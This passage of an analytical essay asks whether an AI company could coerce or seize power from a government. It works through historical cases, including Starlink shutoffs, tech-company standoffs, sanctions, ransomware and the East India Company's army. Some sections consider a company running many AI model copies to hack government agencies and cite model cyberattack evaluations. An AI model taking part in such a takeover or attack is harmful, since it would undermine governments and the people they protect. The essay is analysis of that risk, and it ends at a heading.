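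China stopped a much larger company even faster. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai criticising financial regulators. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock-market listing to date. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and Ant agreed to restructure itself under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

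French police arrested Pavel Durov, who founded and runs the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris on 24 August 2024. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed on Telegram and of refusing to help investigators. Judges released him after four days on bail of €5 million and barred him from leaving the country. A month later, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. By Telegram's own figures, the number of French requests it answered rose from about ten in the first half of 2024 to several hundred in the last quarter, although Durov said little had changed.

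### Governments that backed down

Durov had beaten a government before. In 2018 Russia ordered internet providers to block Telegram because it would not give the security service the means to read users' messages. Telegram kept moving its traffic to new internet addresses, many of them rented from Amazon and Google. The regulator blocked millions of these addresses, which disrupted unrelated shops, banks and games, but most users could still send messages, and officials kept using the app. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020. Durov and his engineers lived abroad, so the security service could not reach them in person.

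Apple resisted the US government from inside the country. In February 2016 a judge ordered it to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. Apple refused and challenged the order. The day before the hearing, the government said it might have another way to unlock the phone, and a week later it dropped the case because an outside contractor had succeeded. The government gave up its demand but got what it wanted, as it largely has with Anthropic.

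| Dispute | What the state demanded | What it did or threatened | What the company could withhold | How it ended | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Anthropic, 2026 | Drop two limits on military use | Designation, loss of federal business, Defense Production Act | Approval of two uses, future models | Anthropic kept its limits and lost military work | Unresolved after nine months |
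| Russia and Apple and Google, 2021 | Remove an opposition app | Prison for local staff | App stores | Companies removed the app | About a month, then a day or so after agents visited |
| Brazil and X, 2024 | Block accounts, appoint a representative | National block, fines, frozen accounts | A social network with about 20 million users | X complied | Under six weeks after the block |
| China and Ant, 2020–21 | Accept financial regulation | Cancelled listing, fines | A payments app with about a billion users | Ant restructured | Ten days to stop the listing, under six months for the rest |
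| France and Telegram, 2024 | Help investigators | Arrest, bail, travel ban | User data | Telegram gave more help | About a month |
| Russia and Telegram, 2018–20 | Access to private messages | National block | Encryption keys | Russia gave up | Two years |
| US and Apple, 2016 | Unlock a phone | Court order | Engineers' work | US withdrew | Six weeks |

### What made companies give way

Police detained a company's leader only in France. In Russia security agents threatened to take an executive to prison, and in Brazil, by X's account, a judge threatened arrest. China's government didn't need to threaten Ma publicly, since everyone there knew it could arrest him. In the United States the threat of force was less direct, though Trump did warn of criminal consequences.

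Companies gave way when the state could reach a person or an asset they cared about. Apple and Google had employees in Moscow, and Musk's companies had money in Brazilian banks. Once a company has no employees or assets in a country, the state loses much of its power to compel it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy, and Google moved most of its staff out. Russian courts kept fining Google for blocking pro-government channels on YouTube. By late 2024 the unpaid fines had reached about two undecillion roubles, far more money than exists in the world.

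That does not help an American AI company against its own government. Its leaders, engineers and most valuable data centres are largely in the United States, and they would be hard to move quickly without officials noticing.

American courts protected companies, as they had when Truman seized the steel mills. Judge Lin's injunction took only 17 days to obtain, and the FBI withdrew its demand before a judge could rule on Apple's objections. In Brazil the highest court itself demanded obedience, and judges in Russia and France largely supported the state, although the French judges gradually relaxed the restrictions on Durov. Ma did not publicly challenge China's regulators in court. Whether a company can safely refuse a government therefore depends a good deal on whether that government obeys its judges.

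These seven cases are too few to settle whether governments can still make technology companies comply, and they are famous because somebody resisted. Companies that comply quietly rarely make the news, and neither do officials who decide not to confront a company. The demands were also modest. X lost little by appointing a lawyer, and Telegram's business did not depend on withholding drug dealers' phone numbers. A chief executive who expected to lose his company, or go to prison for a failed coup, would have much more reason to resist.

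Most importantly, none of these companies had a decisive lead in AI. Russia could threaten Google's staff without losing its banks' protection from hackers. The Pentagon was more dependent on Claude, but it had other suppliers within months. In Cotra's scenario, everyone depends on one company, so the Pentagon would have no other supplier.

### What a government gets when it seizes a company

A government that could not persuade such a company might seize it. Police could take its buildings, chips and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The US government would normally have to pay, because the Constitution requires just compensation when it takes private property. Anthropic's listing valued it at more than a trillion dollars, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Taking a copy of the weights might cost far less, but the company would keep its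 own copy and could go on improving it.

A seized model would also fall behind as competing models improved. GPT-4 was the best model in the world when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but within about two years cheaper models, some free to download, outperformed it. Officials could run a seized model for a while with a small team, but they would need the company's researchers to build its successor.

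The American constitution forbids forced labour, and rivals, including foreign ones, would gladly hire researchers who left. Governments still have ways to keep people at work. In 1946 President Truman asked Congress for the power to draft striking railway workers into the army, and the unions settled while he was still speaking. Press reports in 2025 said that some staff at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had to hand in their passports. But a researcher who stays unwillingly can do mediocre work, and a less expert supervisor may not notice.

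A government can lose many of a major industry's skilled staff and stay in power, as Venezuela's did. In the winter of 2002–03 managers and workers at the state oil company, PDVSA, went on strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. He fired about 18,000 of them and restarted production with loyal staff, retired workers and soldiers. Output never fully recovered, but Chávez stayed in power until he died in 2013. Losing an AI company's staff might do more damage, because AI models, unlike oil wells, can become obsolete within two years.

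These limits matter most to a government that wants to use a company's technology. A government that just wants to stop the company from taking power only has to arrest a few people and switch off enough chips. It doesn't need the researchers to cooperate, and it doesn't matter if the model becomes outdated. The company's leaders might already have hidden a copy of the weights, which would probably fit on a portable drive, but they would still need a large data centre to run the model for many users at once.

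## Whether withheld services, money or hacking can compel a government

A company that expected the police to arrive could try to make the government back down first by withdrawing services that officials depend on, using its money against them, or breaking into their computers. States, companies and criminals have all put this kind of pressure on governments, but it has seldom made a government do something it had refused to do.

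### Starlink in 2022 and early 2026

Withholding a service should work best against a customer that desperately needs it and has no other supplier. Ukraine's army is such a customer of Starlink. Its soldiers use the satellite links to watch live drone video, correct artillery fire and steer attack drones.

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops were trying to surround Russian forces near Beryslav, in the southern region of Kherson. Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to shut down Starlink coverage there, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Units lost their communications and the encirclement failed. Musk feared nuclear escalation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

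Nobody in Kyiv could overrule Musk. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could explain little, and Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone in Washington raised the matter with him, according to its investigation as reprinted in The Asian Age (2025). The shutdown may have saved the Russian troops in Beryslav from capture, but they still left that November.

Musk apparently demanded nothing from Ukraine. He wanted to prevent an operation, and cutting the link was enough. In Schelling's terms this was closer to brute force than to coercion, because it didn't require the Ukrainians to agree to anything.

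SpaceX did something similar to Russia in February 2026, this time at Ukraine's request. Russian units were mounting black-market Starlink terminals on drones that struck far behind the front. In late January one such drone reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Within days Ukraine and SpaceX blocked connections on anything moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, then disconnected every terminal whose owner had not registered it. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023.

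Russia's loss of Starlink is the best evidence that a company can do some of an army's work by withholding a service, but Ukrainian soldiers still had to take the ground. Russia continued its own offensive and looked for ways around the block, which Ukrainian sources say included bribery and pressure (blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network*). The loss made Russia's army less effective for a time but did not make its government change course.

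### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Ukraine's own connections slowed down. The Trump administration had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and the president blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys told Ukrainian officials that the administration was frustrated by the strikes. The restrictions on Ukraine's connections began four days later.

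At first drones lost their Starlink connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Interceptor drones need speed to catch Russian attack drones, so the limits weakened Ukraine's air defences. Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026) reported that the limits also hampered drones carrying supplies to soldiers at the front. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks before full speed returned on 24 October, according to a letter to Musk from senators on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026).

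Who ordered the restrictions is still in dispute. They mainly affected Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which relies on Starlink's satellites and whose biggest customer is the Pentagon. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Trump denied ordering them. Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose them under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that access to Starlink was SpaceX's decision. CBS News reported that Musk was behind the disruption (*Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*).

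After the speeds returned, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive strikes, and that the "loophole was closed last week" (Mint's *Who ordered Starlink speed restrictions on Ukraine?*). Trump said he had asked Musk to ease the restrictions.

If the White House gave the order, a state used a chokepoint that a company controlled, as Farrell and Newman would expect. If Musk acted alone, a private citizen spent eleven days weakening the air defences of a country at war, and the president had to ask him to stop. The second version is more alarming, but members of Congress, including Rep. Liccardo, found both disturbing (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In either version, Ukraine could only ask for the service back and depended on someone in Washington to get it restored.

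The pressure doesn't seem to have achieved its supposed purpose. Ukraine does not use Starlink for its long-range attacks on refineries, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*, so slowing the connection could punish Ukraine for the strikes but not prevent them. Forbes reported on 15 October, while the limits were in force, that Zelensky had vowed to renew the strikes. When service returned, Ukraine's defence ministry credited direct dialogue and Zelensky's "firm stance".

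Schelling's conditions for compellence help explain this. Everyone who might have ordered the restrictions denied it, so nobody could openly state a demand or promise to end them. Secrecy protected whoever was responsible from blame but made the threat less useful.

The trouble returned on 12 November, and Zelensky said the new limits had idled 2,000 interceptor drones, according to UA.News' *Kwestia ograniczenia działania Starshield na Ukrainie pozostaje nadal nierozstrzygnięta*. By 27 November the speeds had recovered over Ukrainian-held territory but not over occupied land, where Ukraine wants to intercept jet-powered drones before they get close. On 1 December NATO still couldn't determine who was making the decisions (Voice of America's *Рубіо*).

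Both governments have started to protect themselves. Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is working on satellites, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. That will take time, because SpaceX has launched about 11,000 Starlink satellites since 2019. Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, wrote that it could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control" (Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026)). Senator Richard Blumenthal has given SpaceX until 4 January to produce records he says it failed to hand over, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026).

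An AI company that used its products in this way would face the same problem. It could surprise a government once, but after that every ministry would want a second supplier.

### Microsoft in The Hague and in Israel

The International Criminal Court should be much easier to coerce than Ukraine, because it has no police or army and relies on member states to arrest the people it charges. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider (JusticeInfo, *Life under sanctions*, 2026).

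Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court when it "disconnected" Khan's account, to keep everything else running. Smith's statement is consistent with the disconnection if Khan lost his email while his colleagues kept theirs. Either way, the pressure came from the US government, and Microsoft was at most the means of applying it.

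On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court. American companies have six months to wind down their business with it, though temporary licences allow email and web hosting until April 2027. The court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. Under earlier sanctions on individuals, Judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards, and Judge Nicolas Guillou said he couldn't place an online order if an American intermediary was involved (Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026)).

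The International Criminal Court has not given in so far. Its president, Tomoko Akane, said it would keep carrying out its mandate, and eight allied governments said they would support its work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). This could change, because the full sanctions have not taken effect. But if a court without soldiers can keep working after losing American banks and software, a company that withholds only its own software is unlikely to stop a government that has soldiers.

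In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. After a review, Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers.

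Israel did not overrule Microsoft, and may not have needed to, since the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's sources. Microsoft used its power to stop a customer from using its servers for something it objected to, which is probably all it wanted, but it could not stop the surveillance itself.

### How often economic pressure works

Sanctions are the best-studied way to pressure a government without fighting it. The standard collection of cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, joined by Barbara Oegg for the 2007 edition. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more out of 16 as a success. By this measure, 40 of the 115 cases in the 1990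 edition succeeded, about a third. The 2007 edition covered many more cases and found almost the same rate. Sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was modest, and less than a third of the time when the aim was to change a regime.

Robert Pape, a political scientist, re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five. He thought force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. In eight, the target had not made the concession. Six were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a government's political conduct, and three were too unclear to judge. By his count, the success rate was under 5 per cent.

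Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Elliott replied that her team had asked whether sanctions helped, whereas Pape wanted cases in which sanctions worked without force. Elliott's question makes sense for a president, who can combine sanctions with military force, but Pape's is better for a company without soldiers.

Both counts probably understate the power of economic threats. A government that expects to lose a fight may give in before the other side imposes anything, and such cases are easy to miss. Drezner found in 2003 that sanctions disputes were more likely to produce significant concessions when they ended at the threat stage. An AI company might likewise win substantial concessions from governments that never publicly defied it.

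A company's pressure on a government is weaker than a state's in most ways. The United States can forbid all its banks and exporters to deal with a country and keep the ban in place for decades, while a company can withdraw only its own products and loses the customer's money for as long as it does so. The company's home government can also order it to stop. But a software company can act within minutes, whereas a trade embargo may take months to hurt. A company with the only AI able to do an essential job would also have far more leverage than a state whose target can trade with someone else.

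### Buying a government's agreement

Money can also put direct pressure on a government. After Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001, NML Capital, part of an American hedge fund, bought some of the unpaid bonds cheaply, refused the reduced payments that most other bondholders accepted, and sued. In October 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, the *Libertad*, with sailors aboard. That December, an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship.

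A New York judge did more damage by forbidding Argentina to pay its other bondholders unless it also paid NML and the other holdouts. Argentina refused to pay the holdouts and defaulted again in 2014. In 2016 a new president, Mauricio Macri, settled with them, and NML's parent received about $2.4 billion.

A private fund had made Argentina pay a debt that its government had sworn never to pay. But the fund depended on courts at every stage, and it needed about a decade of litigation and a change of president. It was seeking money under a contract that American judges thought valid, and no judge would have helped it choose Argentina's ministers.

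A company can instead try to buy government officials with campaign spending, well-paid jobs or bribes. This can be very effective when the officials are willing. An official who refuses, however, keeps the powers of office and may use them to prosecute whoever made the offer. Companies also usually keep their money in banks that the state regulates, so a government in a serious fight can freeze it, as Brazil did with Starlink's accounts. Money could still help a company take power if the company used it to pay armed people to act on its behalf.

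### What hacking has achieved

Unlike withholding services, hacking doesn't require the target to be a customer. States have tried to coerce one another by hacking for more than two decades. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, examines operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and finds that only about one in twenty was followed by a concession. States that conceded were usually also under diplomatic, economic or military pressure, so it is hard to know how much the hacking contributed.

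Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan concluded in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that hacking was a weak tool of coercion when used alone. A state can make its threats believable by parading its missiles, but a hacker who shows how he would break in gives the victim a chance to fix the weakness. If he keeps his method secret, the victim may think he is bluffing. The victim also can't be sure that an intruder who has been paid to leave has gone.

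Criminals are more successful at coercion because they ask for less. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, often steal copies, and then demand payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.25 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. In May 2021, a gang called DarkSide forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast. The company paid about $4.4 million within a day or so, and the FBI later recovered roughly half.

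These payments show that hacking can compel an organisation to hand over money. A company will often pay a few million dollars to end a crisis that costs it more every day. A government asked to give up power would be weighing the damage against a much greater loss.

The closest a hacking group has come to trying to bring down a government was Conti's 2022 attack on Costa Rica. In April, Conti, a gang based largely in Russia, broke into the finance ministry and demanded $10 million. President Carlos Alvarado refused. The attack disabled tax and customs systems, so officials had to process imports on paper. Conti raised its demand to $20 million, urged Costa Ricans to protest until the government paid, and said it was determined to overthrow the government through cyberattacks.

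Rodrigo Chaves, who succeeded Alvarado on 8 May after an ordinary election, declared a national emergency and also refused to pay. At the end of the month another gang attacked the public health service, which had to switch off its computers and cancel appointments. The United States offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, and foreign governments and technology companies helped with repairs. The main tax system came back online in June.

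Costa Rica is small and abolished its army in 1948, so it's a fairly easy target. Conti's attack did a lot of damage, but the government survived, partly because other people were willing to help. Conti also had no credible way to take over. It could stop Costa Rica from collecting taxes, but it had no officials to collect them itself, and most of the public blamed the gang rather than rallying to it.

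### What better AI might change

AI is making attacks easier to carry out. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it.

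The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that these models could break into a well-guarded ministry. A government also has employees who can disconnect a machine or go back to paper, as Costa Rica's did. But good human hackers are scarce, and a company could run thousands of copies of a model. It could use them to attack many agencies at once and return after each repair, which would remove the usual reason for waiting out an attack.

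The same test is somewhat reassuring, because a public body was able to measure what the model could do and a competitor's model soon matched it. A government under attack by one company could therefore ask the other for help. It would not have this option in the scenario in Planned Obsolescence, where people need a company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Refusing the company's demands would then hurt a government much more than refusing hurt Costa Rica, because nobody else could repair the damage.

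Hacking would make a minister comply only if it gave the attacker control of something that could injure or detain him, such as the army's robots, and the attacker would then be using someone else's force.

### Licences for private hackers

American law bars companies from attacking anyone's computers on their own initiative, even to retaliate. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into or damage another person's computer without authorisation, with no exception for self-defence. It exempts the lawful work of police and intelligence agencies. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains a similar ban.

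Some legislators want to relax this restriction. In 2017 Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims who notified the FBI enter an attacker's computers to identify him or interrupt the attack. They still couldn't have destroyed other people's data. Congress didn't pass it.

In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed a bill that would let the president commission private operators to go after people he held responsible for cybercrime against the United States. The bill is based on letters of marque, which let private ships capture enemy vessels and which the Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant.

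Supporters of letting companies hack criminals abroad point out that the police often can't reach these criminals, and that private companies employ many of the best hackers. Opponents mainly object that a company may attack the wrong computer, since attackers often work through innocent people's machines, and that a foreign government might retaliate against the United States for an American company's actions.

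A hacking licence would delegate force to an AI company. It would not legalise an attack on the American government, which could cancel it at any time, but it would give the company a lawful reason to hire a team, give the team models without the usual restrictions and practise on real targets. The team would keep its skills if the licence were cancelled. A government that issued such licences would be wise to exclude the best AI companies, though they would probably be the most effective participants.

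### Applying the three tests

| Substitute | Imposes a cost the target cannot avoid? | Makes a person who refuses comply? | Keeps working once the target uses force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a service | Yes, until the target finds another supplier | No | Only if the state can't seize the service or run it without the company |
| Money | Sometimes, usually with a court's help | No | No, because the state can freeze it |
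| Hacking | Yes, usually for days or weeks | No, unless it gives control of weapons | Only while the attackers stay out of reach |

The third test is harder for an AI company to pass than it was for most of the people in these cases. Ukraine had no power over SpaceX, and Costa Rica's police could not raid a gang in Russia. But the police could easily find an American AI company that attacked its own government, and they would probably arrest its chief executive and switch off its data centres before most ministries had repaired their computers.

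Withholding services and hacking are therefore mainly useful for resisting a government, and they are most likely to work against a foreign one that can't arrest the company's staff. At home they might persuade officials to negotiate, as the Pentagon's dependence on Claude may have done, or disrupt a raid for a few days. Money is better suited to influencing who governs, through means that are also open to everyone else.

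A company could not rule by withholding services, spending money or hacking, because none of these methods can make reluctant police officers, judges or tax inspectors do their jobs. A few days of disruption would be most useful to a company that was already close to having its own soldiers or robots.

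## What happened when companies did wield force

Companies have had their own soldiers before. From the seventeenth century, several European governments gave trading companies the right to arm themselves and make war, and the English East India Company went on to rule most of India. Later companies kept private police in their own countries or sent soldiers to fight for foreign governments. Their history is the best evidence of how a business acquires coercive force and how hard it is for a state to take it away.

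### How a trading company acquired an army

A chartered company was a trading company with a monopoly granted by a monarch or parliament, usually over trade with one part of the world. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it the sole right to English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. A 1661 charter from Charles II also allowed the company to send out warships and soldiers and to make war or peace with non-Christian rulers.

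The political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, use the term "company-states" for companies that investors owned for profit but that could also hold trials, mint coins, collect taxes and negotiate treaties. Seventeenth-century rulers delegated these powers because they struggled to govern their own countries and had little money for distant fleets. Granting a monopoly cost them almost nothing and persuaded merchants to take the risk. The merchants found it cheaper to provide their own protection than to buy it, and they could use the same ships and guns against competitors.

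For more than a century the East India Company had few soldiers. Its early forces were only a handful of guards at its trading posts (National Army Museum, *Armies of the East India Company*). It finished its first fort in India, at Madras, in 1644 (Welsch 2022, *The Company's Sword*). When the Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, it lost, and the emperor Aurangzeb made it pay a fine before he let it trade again.

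The Company's army began to grow in the 1740s, when the wars between Britain and France spread to India and the Mughal Empire was losing control of its provinces. The Company hired Indian soldiers, called sepoys, and put them under British officers. Soldiering had long been a way to make a living in India, and the Company attracted recruits with good pay and pensions. Bengali bankers also helped fund the Company, paying it more than £4 million to remove a ruler they disliked, according to a book review from the Lowy Institute. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 men.

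The victory at Buxar gave the Company the income it needed for a much larger army. In 1765 it demanded the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province, and the defeated emperor, Shah Alam II, formally granted it. Warren Hastings, the Company's first governor general, later said that its title to Bengal came "from the sword alone". According to Open's *The First Predator*, 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers were effectively ruling the province within a few years. The Company used Bengal's taxes to pay for more soldiers and conquer more land, which it also taxed.

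The East India Company's army probably had fewer men in 1803 than the 260,000 that popular accounts often give. Figures for the Company's three regional armies in an encyclopedia article, *Indian Army*, add up to about 18,000 men in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805. Welsch also puts the 1805 total at a little over 150,000, which she says was larger than the British Army proper. The higher figures may include irregular troops or the soldiers of allied princes. By 1857 the Company had more than 230,000 Indian soldiers, so about 250,000 is a fair estimate of the army's size in its last decades.

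### What the army did to the Company

Conquering Bengal nearly ruined the English East India Company. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people while the Company went on collecting taxes, and in 1772 the Company ran out of money. By the end of the century it was spending half its income on military personnel, according to World History Encyclopedia. Phillips and Sharman describe how the English and the Dutch in Asia both became trapped, needing more land tax to pay for wars and more soldiers to collect and defend that tax, until governing cost more than conquest brought in.

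The army was also hard to control. In 1809 more than 90 per cent of the white officers in the Company's southern territories joined a mutiny that tried to overthrow their governor. A judge there accused them of creating a "stratocracy", a state ruled by its army, and Welsch thinks the word describes the Company's rule long after the mutiny ended. The officers claimed that only they could keep the sepoys obedient, which made them very difficult to dismiss. In the 1760s an Indian officer, Muhammad Yusuf Khan, had tried to become an independent ruler. The directors in London owned a huge army, but their orders took months to reach it.

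Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that the East India Company was a government long before the middle of the eighteenth century, with courts and subjects of its own in its small coastal settlements. Historians had previously treated it as a merchant that became a ruler almost by accident around that time. If Stern is right, the warning signs were the legal powers the Company held while it was still too weak to be a threat. But those powers didn't make the conquest of India inevitable. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in Canada, had similar powers from 1670 and relied mostly on diplomacy, because it needed Indigenous hunters to supply its furs.

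### How Britain took the power back

Many of the politicians who might have restrained the Company had a stake in it. In 1693 a parliamentary investigation found it guilty of bribery. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the House of Commons owned shares in the Company or was paid by it, according to Gautam Mukunda's Bloomberg column, reprinted by ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The historian William Dalrymple says around 40 per cent of members were shareholders in an August 2026 New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. Even the lower figure would have made them one of the largest groups in Parliament. Customs duties on the Company's imports also supplied a tenth of the government's revenue at one time.

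Parliament first intervened when the Company needed a loan. In 1773 the government advanced it £1.4 million, and the Regulating Act set up a governor general and council for Bengal and a royal court in Calcutta. The directors also had to show ministers their correspondence about taxes and war. In the same year Parliament helped the Company sell its surplus tea cheaply in America, where protesters threw some of it into Boston harbour.

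In 1783 ministers tried to take control of the Company away from its directors. The bill passed the Commons, but George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy, and the Lords rejected it. The India Act of 1784 was a compromise. It created a Board of Control of ministers and other royal advisers, which could direct the Company's civil and military government, while the directors kept the right to hand out most of the jobs. The act also declared conquest in India repugnant to the honour of the nation. The Company's governors nevertheless conquered far more land over the next forty years than they had before, sometimes with ministers' approval.

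The Charter Act of 1813 ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India but let it keep its monopolies of the tea trade and trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended those monopolies too and told the Company to stop trading altogether. From then on it governed India on the Crown's behalf and paid its shareholders a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes. It still had its army, and as late as 1853 it kept the right to appoint its own European officers.

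In May 1857 sepoys of the East India Company's Bengal Army rebelled at Meerut, and the revolt spread across northern India. British troops and loyal sepoys put it down with great brutality. Parliament abolished the Company's rule in 1858, and the Crown took over its territory and army. Some of its European soldiers protested that they had enlisted with a company and could not be transferred without their consent. About 10,000 of them took a discharge. The Company closed in 1874.

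Eighty-five years passed between Parliament's first act to control the East India Company and the act that ended its rule. The state first supervised the company, then took away its trade, and took over its army only after the rebellion of 1857. One reason it left the army until last is that the army was useful to Britain, fighting in Egypt, Java and China as well as in India, and Indian taxpayers paid for it. For the Indians who had rebelled, the reform replaced one foreign ruler with another.

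### Two other chartered companies

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, used force heavily from the start. Its charter let it build forts, raise soldiers and make treaties in the name of the Dutch state. In the seventeenth century it had the most powerful navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas, and it took several of Portugal's main Asian bases. Its governor general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, had argued that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained". In 1621 he conquered the Banda Islands to control the supply of nutmeg, and his men killed, enslaved or drove out almost everyone who lived there.

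By the late eighteenth century the Dutch East India Company's governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands, but for most of that century governing them cost more than trade brought in. The Dutch government took over the company's management in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799. The company was bankrupt by then, so the state avoided anything like the British struggle with shareholders in Parliament.

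European governments tried chartered companies again in the 1880s, mainly in Africa, and Phillips and Sharman rate the results between disappointing and farcical. The British South Africa Company, founded by the diamond magnate Cecil Rhodes, received its charter in 1889. Its police and volunteers conquered much of what is now Zimbabwe, using early machine guns against Ndebele warriors.

It then tried to overthrow the government of the neighbouring Transvaal, an independent republic with enormous gold mines. Its rulers were Boers, who were mostly descended from Dutch settlers. Rhodes and his associates planned for foreign residents of Johannesburg to rise up, so that company forces could come to their aid. On 29 December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, who governed the company's territory, crossed the border with about 500 men. The uprising barely happened. Jameson's men failed to cut the telegraph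 line to Pretoria, the capital, and Boer riflemen surrounded them and forced their surrender on 2 January.

The Jameson Raid, one of the few known attempts by a company to seize a country with its own armed men, lasted five days. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony, and Jameson went to prison in London. Britain put the company's police under an imperial officer but let the company keep its charter. The company governed until 1923 without paying its shareholders a dividend.

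### Company force at home

In the United States, companies used force mostly against their own workers. In 1892 the steelworkers' union at Homestead, Pennsylvania, was fighting a pay cut. Henry Clay Frick, who ran Carnegie Steel, wanted to reopen the mill without the union, so he hired 300 men from the Pinkerton detective agency, which supplied guards to employers. They came up the river on two barges before dawn on 6 July. Workers and townspeople fired on them for about twelve hours, until the Pinkertons surrendered and had to walk through a crowd that beat them. At least ten people died.

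Six days later the governor of Pennsylvania sent in more than 8,000 state militia. Frick's private force could not make the strikers comply once they shot back, but the strikers did not fight the militia. The company brought in replacement workers, and the strike had collapsed by the end of November. The company got what it wanted because the governor's decision happened to suit it.

In 1893 Congress banned the federal government from hiring employees of the Pinkerton agency or any "similar organization". The ban is still law, but a federal appeals court decided in 1977 that it covers only firms that offer quasi-military forces for hire, so federal agencies can employ ordinary contract guards. Private companies could still hire Pinkertons under the federal ban, but many states forbade anyone to bring in armed guards from outside the state.

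Pennsylvania had also let companies employ their own police. An 1865 law allowed railways to hire officers commissioned by the governor, and the state extended it to collieries and ironworks the next year. The companies paid these Coal and Iron Police, who had the powers of public officers. They were most effective when they worked with the courts. In the 1870s the president of the Reading Railroad hired the Pinkertons to infiltrate the Molly Maguires, a secret society he blamed for murders in the coalfields. Company police made many of the arrests, he helped to prosecute, and the state hanged 20 men.

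Unlike the Coal and Iron Police, who worked directly for companies, Starbase's planned police officers will work for a city, even if SpaceX employees help to run it. In 1929, some Coal and Iron Police officers beat a miner named John Barkoski to death, and public anger turned against the system. Governor Gifford Pinchot revoked all the commissions in 1931, 66 years after the first law. He could end the system with little more than a signature because the officers' powers had always come from the governor.

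### Companies hired to fight

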